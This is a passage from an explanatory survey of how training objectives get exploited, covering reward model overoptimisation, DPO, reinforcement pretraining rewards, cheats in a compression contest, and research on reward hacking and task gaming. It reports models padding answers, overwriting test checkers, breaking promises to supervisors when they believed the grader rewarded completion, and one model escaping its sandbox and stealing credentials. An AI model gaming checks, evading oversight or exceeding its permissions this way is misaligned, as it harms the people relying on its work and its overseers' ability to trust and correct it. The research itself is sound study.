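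Models that consider long stretches of text at once raise another worry. Suppose someone asks a model to name a promising material for solar cells, then trains it on papers about whichever material it names. If papers on pyrite are confusing and papers on hematite are clear, the model might choose hematite because that makes the text as a whole seem more plausible. A model with consistent probabilities would not do this, because if pyrite is the likely answer, confusing papers about pyrite are likely too. A model that relies on rules of thumb still might, much as people sometimes reject a well-supported claim because its consequences seem strange. The researcher who raised this possibility later came to see it as an ordinary reasoning error that further training would tend to correct.

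Predictions can also become self-fulfilling without any such error. Suppose managers secretly read a model's forecasts of their company's share price and take steps to raise the price whenever the model forecasts a fall. Forecasts of a fall then keep failing, while forecasts of a rise tend to come true, so training gradually removes the forecasts of a fall. The data now depend on the forecasts, which give a badly distorted picture of the company, even though gradient descent was not optimizing for data that are easier to predict.

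In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) show that a broad class of training algorithms reaches this kind of stability. The average loss of these "no-regret" algorithms eventually comes close to that of the best single model for the data that actually arrived. Gradient descent is one of them, for suitable losses. They prove that choosing at random among the models such an algorithm has produced gives a stable mixture, meaning one that fits the data its own use produces, however strongly or abruptly the data respond.

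The randomness is necessary because a single stable model may not exist. In one example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½ and 0 otherwise, so repeated retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Choosing with equal probability between a prediction just above ½ and one just below it produces each outcome half the time, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better on those outcomes.

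A stable model can still lead to a bad outcome. In the bank-run example, retraining from any forecast above 60% leads to 90%, and from any forecast below 60% to 10%, so the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where methods that look for a stable model end up at the model with the highest loss, once the model's effect on the data is included. Oesterheld and colleagues still see a safety advantage in such methods, because the methods lead to accurate predictions without choosing among the fixed points to serve another aim.

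### Credit from an outer loop

Besides training a model by gradient descent, developers usually compare versions of it and keep the better ones. This comparison can reward effects that the gradient leaves out. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a model causes in its own future inputs. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learning algorithm would not find that behaviour more often than by chance.

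In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but, if the other number normally has a variance of 1, removes an expected squared error of 1 in the next. Learners trained only by gradient descent almost never increased their current error to reduce their later error.

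Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to make the wrong prediction, probably because a learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 had an easier next round, ranked higher and got copied. The loss function was the same throughout, and each learner still followed the gradient of its immediate loss.

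A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent 0.5 in the current round and raises its next reward by 1. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so the intended behaviour was always to defect. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also produced it in three of the five runs shown, even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating in the previous round, so the algorithm can credit the current move with a reward earned by the previous one. Setting an algorithm to ignore future rewards therefore does not always hide the incentive to influence them.

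The proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from its actions goes to another learner. This reduced undesired behaviour almost to the level of gradient descent alone, but small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where the recommendations changed both readers' interests and which readers came back. The recommender was trained to predict clicks. Population-based training raised its accuracy faster than gradient descent alone, but also changed the readership and its interests faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%. The simulation shows that the method of choosing among models can increase these changes, but not how much real recommenders alter their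 users, because Krueger and colleagues built the shifts into it. A company that updated a recommender every day but kept whichever version had the most clicks after three months would be running a similar outer loop.

### Predicting a world that contains predictors

The question is harder to answer for language models because the text they learn from describes forecasts and their effects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a model trained on historical data that people later ask about the future. None of the model's predictions affected its training data, so training neither rewarded nor penalised it for taking its own influence into account, which is another case of underspecification. The paper concludes that whether the model does so later depends on how it generalises.

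Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. A model that accounts for this might look for a forecast that comes true because people believe it, such as a decline that sets off a wave of selling. Even a model that optimized only the accuracy of its current prediction would have an incentive to choose forecasts that make the outcome nearly certain. They point out that highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They argue that this behavior is plausible and would be dangerous, but don't claim that models will generally behave this way.

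Several of the remedies Hubinger and colleagues suggest try to stop a model's answers from influencing its score. Users could ask only about the past, or ask what would happen in a world where a random draw had led everyone to ignore the model's answer. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about the latter approach because other AI systems might predict what the model would have written and act on that. They are somewhat more hopeful about asking about worlds without powerful AI. Ideally, they would want a predictor that never considers the consequences of its answers, but they doubt that anyone knows how to train one reliably.

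Web text written by earlier models brings this influence closer to training itself. Suppose 70% of human-written answers to some question are false, and a fifth of the answers in the next corpus come from a model that always gives the most common answer. The share of false answers rises to 76%, and the lowest possible expected loss on that answer falls from 0.611 to 0.551 nats. The older model's output therefore makes the answer easier for the next model to predict while making that model less truthful.

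Whether this meets the condition for exploitation by influence depends on whether we consider one model or the whole series. A single model can't change its own corpus, but a series of models can influence later corpora, because the outputs of one enter the training data of the next. This influence isn't exploitation, because ordinary pretraining doesn't reward the older model for its successor's lower loss, and the rise to 76% came only from the older model picking the likeliest answer. It would become exploitation if developers repeatedly kept the kinds of model whose successors scored best, since those could be the models that made the web most predictable.

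Hubinger and colleagues add in a note that data shaped by a close predecessor can contain something similar to self-reference. If a corpus recorded both an older model's forecasts and what people did because of them, a new model could learn how forecasts by systems like itself change events. Training would reward that knowledge only because it helps the model predict the corpus. Pretraining on the finished corpus neither rewards nor penalises the model for also using the knowledge to choose its own forecasts.

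## What happens when a second optimizer searches against a trained model?

Every trained model makes errors on some inputs, and the harm from those errors depends partly on how often the inputs occur. If another process selects inputs by the model's scores, rare errors can become common. Chu and colleagues did this to CycleGAN when they searched for a map that one of its networks would turn into a chosen photograph. In language model training, the usual target of such a search is a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a human judge.

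### A classifier of human preferences

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The network scores the answers r₁ and r₂ and predicts that people will prefer the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the first answer scores one point higher, this probability is 73%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the recorded choices, which is ordinary supervised learning with two classes, so the reward model can learn dataset artifacts like any other classifier.

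Length is the best-known artifact. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that raters often find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. Suppose people prefer the longer of two similar answers 62% of the time when it is 100 words longer. A reward model can fit this by adding 0.5 points per 100 words, and its predictions will be accurate as long as the answers differ by about that much. A developer then trains a language model, called the policy, to maximise the score. If the policy pads an answer with 1,000 extra words, the answer gains five points, and the reward model predicts that 99.3% of people will prefer the padded version. Raters never compared answers that differed this much in length, so the error added nothing to the reward model's training loss.

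Singhal and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that policies lengthened their answers during training by adding repetition and empty phrases, and that length explained much of the apparent improvement.

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to make reward models depend less on such cues. They used fixed rules to change each preferred answer's formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content the same. If this changes the answer's score lead over the rejected one, the reward model has been relying on style, and the method gives that pair less weight in the next update. For example, a pair whose lead falls from 1.2 points to 0.9 gets a weight of 0.7 instead of 1.

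Liu and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, where a reward model picks the better of two answers. On the hardest questions, an ordinary reward model with 4 billion parameters was right 41.3% of the time, which is worse than chance and suggests that the cues pointed to the wrong answer. The new method raised this to 50.0%. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on the easy questions stayed at about 91% for the smaller model and 90% for the larger one, so a model can score well on easy comparisons while relying heavily on style. Computing the weights once, before training, lowered the smaller model's accuracy on hard questions to 38.5%, because its reliance on particular cues developed during training. The tests used only fixed comparisons, and a policy that searches for high scores might find cues that the method's rules don't cover.

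### Measuring the damage

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the search continues. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used 90% of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

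They optimised against the proxy with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, so the policy's parameters don't change. Reinforcement learning updates the parameters, using the proxy's score as the reward. They measured how far each method moved the answers from those of the original policy by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

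The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. These formulas fitted the gold score well, with separate values of α and β for each method:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score, relative to the start | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at which it peaks | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.7 times the peak distance |

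The last two rows follow from the first by calculus. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000. Its prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat guessing, and using four times as many comparisons helped but training four times on the same ones did not. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes Gao and colleagues tried, reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points and had almost equal gaps between proxy and gold scores. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early.

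Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because the gold score would still rise with the proxy score, as in the worked example of selection. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which the policy reaches answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Whether quality eventually falls depends on what kind of errors the proxy makes, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they call the fall a "structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified objective.

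The experiment also does not measure errors that the gold model shares with its human raters. If both favour confident nonsense, the gold score will rise as the outputs contain more of it.

Gao and colleagues did not expect to capture cases where a policy actively manipulates the proxy, because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warned that their formulas might fail for models that were powerful enough. By 2026, Wang and colleagues had listed such manipulation among the known forms of reward hacking. Their examples include answers that contain instructions to an AI judge and agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

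Policies can still exploit better reward models. Wang and colleagues report that reward models which reason before giving a score do better on validation comparisons, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a reward model that scores each step of a solution learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that scored highly. With a reward model trained without human labels, exploitation took longer to appear, but the policy then learned to put its whole solution into one long step.

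One remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model on them. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula implies that splitting the search into k rounds raises the gold score by βd log k. At the distance where the score from a single round peaks, four rounds would give a score about 2.4 times as high. Gao and colleagues expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds, and Wang and colleagues cite later work in which the benefit shrank with each round.

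### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

−log σ(β log [π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log [π(l)/π₀(l)]),

where π is the policy's probability for an answer, π₀ is the probability given by the original model, and β controls how closely the policy should stay to that model. The policy writes no answers during training and nothing scores its output, so DPO is supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

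Direct alignment methods such as DPO show a decline similar to the one seen in reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people. As the policies moved away from the original model, their win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. Policies allowed to move far often did best after only a quarter of the data.

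Memorisation is an unlikely cause of such an early decline, because the policy had not yet seen any pair twice. The training loss also had little relationship to the win rate. GPT-4's preferences are a proxy for people's, but that doesn't explain why its ratings fell.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to what the loss leaves open. It depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair, so very different policies can have the same loss:

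| Answer | Original model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Rejected | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All others | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Both policies make the preferred answer nine times as likely as the rejected one, up from 1.5 times, so they have the same DPO loss. But Policy B gives 90% probability to answers nobody has compared, and makes even the preferred answer less likely than before. In a small artificial task with one recorded preference, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

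The summaries improved at first even as the probability of preferred answers fell, so a falling probability isn't always a bad sign. But DPO's loss keeps falling as the probability ratio between the preferred and rejected answers grows, so training has no natural stopping point. IPO aims for a fixed difference instead and was less prone to decline. Smaller models relied more on length, which is an artifact, but correcting for it did not stop the decline.

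DPO is therefore closer to underspecification than to the search in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Policies A and B have the same training loss, so Policy B gains nothing by favouring unseen answers. The term "overoptimisation" describes the shape of the curve in both cases, but the causes differ. A reward-trained policy reaches bad answers because they score well, while a DPO policy can reach bad answers that its training loss never scores.

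### Rewarding the next token

Reinforcement learning can also replace the loss in next-token prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter language model reason about a passage before predicting what comes next. The reward was 1 if the prediction matched the text exactly and ended where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. Without the second condition, the model could have earned the reward on many tokens by predicting only the space they begin with.

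Training on mathematical text raised accuracy on the hardest tokens from 20.43%, for the original model without reasoning, to 23.75%. Dong and colleagues argue that a fixed reward rule "inherently minimizes the risk of reward hacking" because there is no learned judge to exploit. They contrast it with an earlier method, Quiet-STaR, which rewarded reasoning that made the following text more predictable. Models tended to exploit that reward by repeating the target token in their reasoning.

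The rule removes the learned judge, but it also changes the target. When a model answers with one token, its average reward is the probability that the token is correct, so it does best by always choosing the most likely one. The proof that cross-entropy can't be gamed no longer applies, although giving up accurate probabilities for accurate guesses isn't reward hacking.

Dong and colleagues also tried a reward that gave partial credit for a wrong token, equal to the probability the model assigned to it. A model could therefore earn almost full credit by becoming almost certain of a wrong token. Performance was generally about the same as with the original reward, which suggests that the model didn't learn to exploit this loophole. If so, the absence of hacking in short runs on mathematical text doesn't show that a reward has no loopholes.

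In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the reward again. They had models predict whole sentences, and because a prediction can be right without matching word for word, they used another language model to judge whether the meaning matched. This brought back the learned judge, so the argument that there is no judge to fool doesn't cover this method. Their first version required predictions to have the same content as the next sentence, and it worked poorly because predictions often covered several sentences. They then accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of the following passage, and benchmark scores improved.

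In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) returned to log-probabilities. They reward a piece of reasoning with the log-probability the model gives the actual next token after that reasoning, minus the log-probability a slowly updated copy of the model gives the token without reasoning. They keep the copy slightly out of date partly to limit reward hacking, but in their published algorithm it has no effect on which reasoning training favours. Training compares each reward with the average for several pieces of reasoning about the same token, so the copy's log-probability cancels out. If two pieces of reasoning give the token log-probabilities of −1 and −2 and the copy gives it −3, the rewards are 2 and 1. If the copy gives it −10, the rewards are 9 and 8. In both cases, the rewards are half a point above and below their average.

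The reward is therefore similar to the one Dong and colleagues criticised. Even so, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.03 on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 30.85 after ordinary pretraining on the same text. Reasoning that merely repeated a guess at the next token probably wouldn't have helped this much.

Small changes to such a reward can greatly affect which reasoning it favors. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) examines RLPR, which rewards reasoning according to the average probability the model then assigns to the tokens of a reference answer. Suppose the answer has four tokens. Reasoning that leads the model to assign 0.9 to three of them and 0.01 to the crucial one scores 0.68, while reasoning that leads it to assign 0.6 to all four scores only 0.6. The paper suggests that this is why RLPR's reasoning collapsed during training, since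 empty reasoning may be enough to predict the easy tokens. Using the geometric mean instead reverses the ranking, with scores of 0.29 and 0.6. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average log-probability, so this change returns the reward to the pretraining criterion. The log-probability rewards in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) do the same.

Dong and colleagues' claim has held for their own exact-match rule, in that none of these papers reports a model earning that reward without predicting the text. It does not hold for fixed rules in general. *MaskSearch* (2025) trained models to search for information removed from a text, and rewarded them for the share of the correct answer's tokens that appeared in their response. The models added irrelevant text, and when the researchers penalised length, they listed many possible answers within the limit.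 Replacing the rule with a learned judge solved the problem, which is the opposite of what Dong and colleagues' argument would suggest. The evidence on reinforcement pretraining comes mostly from small models and mathematics. *LoopRPT* (2026), a variant of the method, used models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters.

### When the searcher can edit the code

Ordinary cross-entropy can be exploited too if the search covers more than a model's parameters. In 2026, OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest to build the language model with the lowest loss on held-out text. An entry could take up at most 16 megabytes and had to run in under ten minutes on eight processors. The contest measured loss in bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text (*Parameter Golf*, 2026). OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244.

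Some entries scored far lower by adding a cache that counted which tokens had followed each short sequence. In a valid model, the probabilities of all next tokens add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. These entries looked up the token that actually came next and adjusted only its probability. The cache was also so crowded that unrelated sequences shared counters, which pushed its estimate towards 1 for almost any token.

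Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, the cache gives it 1, and the program averages the two. The reported probability is 0.6, and the loss falls from 1.61 nats to 0.51. If the program treated all 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary the same way, their probabilities would add up to 512.5. The proof that accurate probabilities score best requires a total of at most 1, so it doesn't apply to this program. One entry scored 1.1216 without its cache and 0.9633 with it.

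Other entries went through the test text twice and were scored on the second pass, after the program had seen the answers. Two of these scored about 0.1, which would mean compressing the text to little more than 1% of its size. Miscounting bytes could also improve a score. Overstating the count by 10% would lower the starting model's score to 1.1131 without changing its predictions. The contest's FAQ, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, warns that such errors lead to disqualification.

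Gradient descent could not have found any of these tricks in the starting model, because it adjusts only the parameters, and the model's last step rescales its outputs to add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. A person or coding agent can rewrite that step, change the order in which the program reads the text, or alter the byte count. Both searches used the same loss formula, but only the person or agent could change how the program applied it, which makes these cases exploitation by influence. They also differ from overuse of a test set, because a longer test text would not have made the scores any more valid.

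The people involved may not have meant to cheat. Maio's *Return to the Competition*, a participant's diary, describes the 27 March ban on these caches as a "rug pull" that put an entry with a score of 0.9642 at risk on the day Maio wrote about it. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that most participants used coding agents, and that when an invalid entry scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. An agent could do this because it understood the flaw in the scoring, or just because the entry was near the top of the leaderboard. Only the first would be strategic exploitation, and the scores don't show which reason applied.

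## Can a model learn to game tasks from training that had nothing to game?

In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, a coding agent got a better score by copying an invalid entry, but that score played no part in the agent's training. People often call such cheating "reward hacking", and they use the same term for the boat that circled in the lagoon. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the two meanings.

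The first meaning of "reward hacking" covers the boat, whose training reward favoured behaviour that its developers did not want. Diagnosing this requires knowing which reward trained the model. The second meaning is task gaming, or cheating on a task stated in the prompt. An observer can recognise it without knowing anything about the training. In one example, the task is to write a haiku about nature, and the prompt includes a warning that the judge will look at its syllables and count its nature words. The reply begins with the word "tree" five times. The essay suggests keeping "reward hacking" for the first meaning, and the term has only that meaning below.

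A model can exploit its training reward without gaming any task. If a reward model scores responses slightly too highly for using the word "genuinely", training can make a chatbot overuse the word, but the chatbot has not cheated on any task a user gave it.

The opposite case is harder to establish, because outsiders rarely know what a company's training rewarded. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. It treats cheating on those tests as evidence that the models learned during training to cheat for higher reward. The essay calls this plausible but unproven, since correct rewards could also have taught a persistence that turns into cheating when honest attempts fail. Supervised experiments can test such alternatives, because the researchers know exactly what the loss scored.

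### Documents about a model that cheats

Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, used a language model to write two collections of fictional documents about Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. Claude tries to maximise reward and cheats whenever it can in one collection, and never cheats in the other. The documents discuss cheating but don't demonstrate it. The researchers further pretrained several models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks that encouraged shortcuts, such as writing a highly positive technical review of a phone.

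In the model labelled XL, the rate of cheating was 4.7% before training on the documents, 9.1% after training on those about a cheating Claude, and 3.5% after training on the others. In a version of Claude Haiku, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Two smaller models each failed to respond to one of the collections. The criteria for cheating were loose. One was whether the text used pretentious language, which an honest answer might also use.

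In a clearer test, the models could overwrite the function that checked their code. After brief reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on the cheating documents tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model that had seen neither collection. More realistic post-training reduced the rate to about zero, but some weaker effects on milder behaviour, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, remained.

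The models were trained on the documents with the ordinary next-token loss. Cheating on a task could not lower this loss, because the documents contained no tasks. The loss also did not require the models to cheat later, because a model could predict every sentence about a cheating Claude and still do its own work honestly. The change therefore came from how the models generalised. It also took a lot of text, about 150 million tokens at the end of pretraining, although most of the effect appeared within the first 59 million.

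### Demonstrations of cheating

Examples of cheating have a more direct effect. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* (2025) uses 8,993 generated tasks. Each prompt states that the model is undergoing reinforcement learning and describes how a program will calculate its reward. In one task, a drone surveys a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for every hot spot it records. It can earn more points by setting fire to pallets with its welding torch and then deleting the torch from its log.

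The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks in which cheating could do only minor harm. Each task came with one response that earned the most reward available, by cheating where possible. They then tested the model on tasks where cheating meant causing serious harm and evading oversight. Successful cheating rose from 28% to 78%. In a second experiment, all the training tasks lacked oversight, so the examples could not show how to evade it, but cheating on the same kind of test rose from 23% to 50%. GPT-4.1-mini changed very little in the second experiment.

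No program ever issued the rewards that the prompts described. The loss was cross-entropy on the demonstrated commands, so the best-fitting model would cheat wherever the examples did, much as a model trained on a corpus full of falsehoods repeats them. These researchers wanted a model that cheats, but a developer who collected such examples by accident would have a misspecified target. *Countdown-Code* reports that models can learn to manipulate a test program when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples do so.

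EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that GPT-OSS models carried cheating over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The prompts may also partly explain the jump to 78%. The researchers acknowledge that all the tasks had a similar structure, and that a prompt explaining the reward in detail may lead a model to role-play as a reward maximiser.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

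Training can make a model cheat more even when none of the training examples ends in cheating. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) describes an experiment with three steps.

1. GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing code specially for the wrong one. It did so 28% of the time.
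2. The researchers kept only honest solutions. They sampled ten responses to each problem, used a language model to detect cheating, and removed two or three cheats that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating.

The resulting model cheated significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in place during training, the same examples made it cheat less.

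The most likely explanation is that the filter checked only the final code, while the loss also covered the reasoning before it. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In a response with 180 tokens of reasoning and 20 of code, 90% of the terms in the loss come from text the filter did not check. Trained without the system prompt, the model learned to produce this reasoning unprompted, and on new problems the reasoning sometimes led to a cheat. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports the reverse effect, in which models cheat less after training on responses that were written under prompts discouraging cheating and then paired with prompts permitting it.

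Cheating did not improve the model's score on this signal. A model that cheated 28% of the time would give honest responses a total probability of 0.72, which would add at least 0.33 nats to its average loss on examples that are all honest. With unlimited examples, the best-fitting model would talk about the tests and then solve the problem properly every time. The code in the examples was therefore a sound target, and the cheating came from how the model generalised after a small amount of training. One reader of the study predicted that much longer training on such examples would push cheating below its original level, but nobody has reported testing this.

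The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. This counts against the idea that the examples carried only a hidden statistical trace of GPT-4o-mini, which other models would be unlikely to pick up. A critic objected that removing cheats makes the training examples differ from the model's test outputs, although the researchers had described the two distributions as identical. The researchers also did not train on the code alone, which would have tested the explanation directly. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* covers one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and its researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat.

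### What a cheating model reveals about its training

Someone who saw only these models' outputs could not tell which had read about cheating, which had copied it and which had copied honest answers. *Honesty to Subterfuge* adds a case with no further training, in which GPT-4o gamed tasks after repeatedly reflecting on its attempts within the prompt. Seeing a model cheat therefore doesn't show that it exploited its training signal. The LessWrong essay makes this point about a paper that explains specification gaming with examples from reinforcement learning, then demonstrates it with chatbots that cheated at chess. The chess games are evidence of task gaming, but the paper did not examine any training process.

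Exploited rewards may still be the most common cause in practice. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. It learned to cheat in them. In simulated security tests, it then broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack, which links the attacks to the training.

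### Calling every loss a reward

A critic could link cheating to exploitation again by defining the score in any training process as an implicit reward. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, that reward would be the log-probability of the training text. Every unwanted behaviour would then seem to exploit a misspecified reward. The LessWrong essay raises this objection and replies that the definition is too broad to be useful. It also calls the definition unnatural, because people don't usually think of pretraining as having a misspecified reward.

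The three experiments provide a stronger reply. GPT-4.1 did earn implicit reward by cheating, because its examples contained cheats. The models that read about a cheating Claude neither gained nor lost reward by gaming tasks, because their training text contained no tasks. GPT-4o-mini would have lost at least 0.33 nats of reward by cheating, according to the calculation above. So only the first case looks like exploitation of an implicit reward. To cover the other two, the critic would have to choose a reward afterwards to fit whatever the model did. Such a reward always exists, because a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, but it doesn't explain why the model behaved that way.

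### Do models aim at reward?

The distinction between reward hacking and task gaming is harder to draw if a model knows how training scores it and pursues that score. Training is then itself a task with a metric, and exploiting the reward games that task. A commenter on the essay argued that if the task need not appear in the prompt, a fully aware model that hacks its reward is always task gaming. The essay accepts that the two are nearly the same for such a "reward seeker".

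Knowing what its grader rewards is not enough for this, because a model might disregard that knowledge. Even if all reward hacking by aware models is task gaming, some task gaming is not reward hacking, since GPT-4o-mini gamed its task without exploiting its training signal.

The essay's author knew of no reward seekers, and some alignment researchers had long argued against expecting them. They think reward strengthens whatever computation led to it and need not become something the model pursues. In the cheating seen in 2025, they see a model that writes the expected test results into its code as having found an unintended solution to its task. A model aiming at reward would instead search for whatever maximised its reward function, or tamper with that function. When Anthropic trained a model on increasingly gameable tasks and then gave it the chance to edit its reward function, the model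 made the edit in well under 1% of trials.

Others reply that models such as OpenAI's o3 will do novel things that training never rewarded to "solve the task", and that tampering with test code is closer to seeking reward than to doing what people intended. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't resolve the dispute, because a remark about getting a higher reward can reflect any of several motives.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested a model's motives by changing its beliefs about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of fictional documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe only what each party prefers, because a model trained on descriptions of cheating models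 might imitate them, as Hu and colleagues' models may have done. The researchers then asked each copy to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task.

| Checkpoint from o3's reinforcement learning | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In tests using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. A separate model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared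 with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results make the claim that nobody has observed reward seekers out of date, at least for models without safety training. Qi and colleagues' model would even tamper with its own reward function, though it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader. The results also provide evidence of strategic exploitation that high scores alone could not provide.

But we still can't safely infer that a model seeks reward because it cheats. A shorter account of the o3 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, points out that a model may habitually skip difficult tests without reasoning about reward, and that a reward seeker may behave well. The measurement also can't distinguish a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification.

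## How can an experiment tell the failures apart, and does the remedy depend on it?

Højmark and colleagues tested o3's motives by changing its beliefs about its grader. Developers need the same approach to tell the other failures apart. Almost any of them could explain a single bad test result, but they respond differently when a developer changes the data, the labels or the training.

### Six changes and what they predict

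1. Add examples from the same source. This shrinks the finite-sample gap. It does not repair a wrong target, and a cue that predicts the label throughout the source will go on predicting it.
2. Correct the labels. If annotators' mistakes made the target wrong, a network trained on the corrected labels should do better on a correctly labelled test.
3. Break the correlation between a suspected cue and the label. A network that relies on the cue will get worse, whether the cue is an informative artifact or just one of several rules that fit equally well. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes a test with buses and trucks. When the researchers raised the correlation between colour and class from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.
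4. Retrain with new random seeds. If the data leave the rule open, different runs may learn different rules, as the copies of ResNet-50 did. A flaw in the target should produce the same defect each time.
5. Raise the optimisation pressure. If training is exploiting a gap, the score will keep rising while performance on the real goal lags further behind, as it did when Gao and colleagues optimised against reward models.
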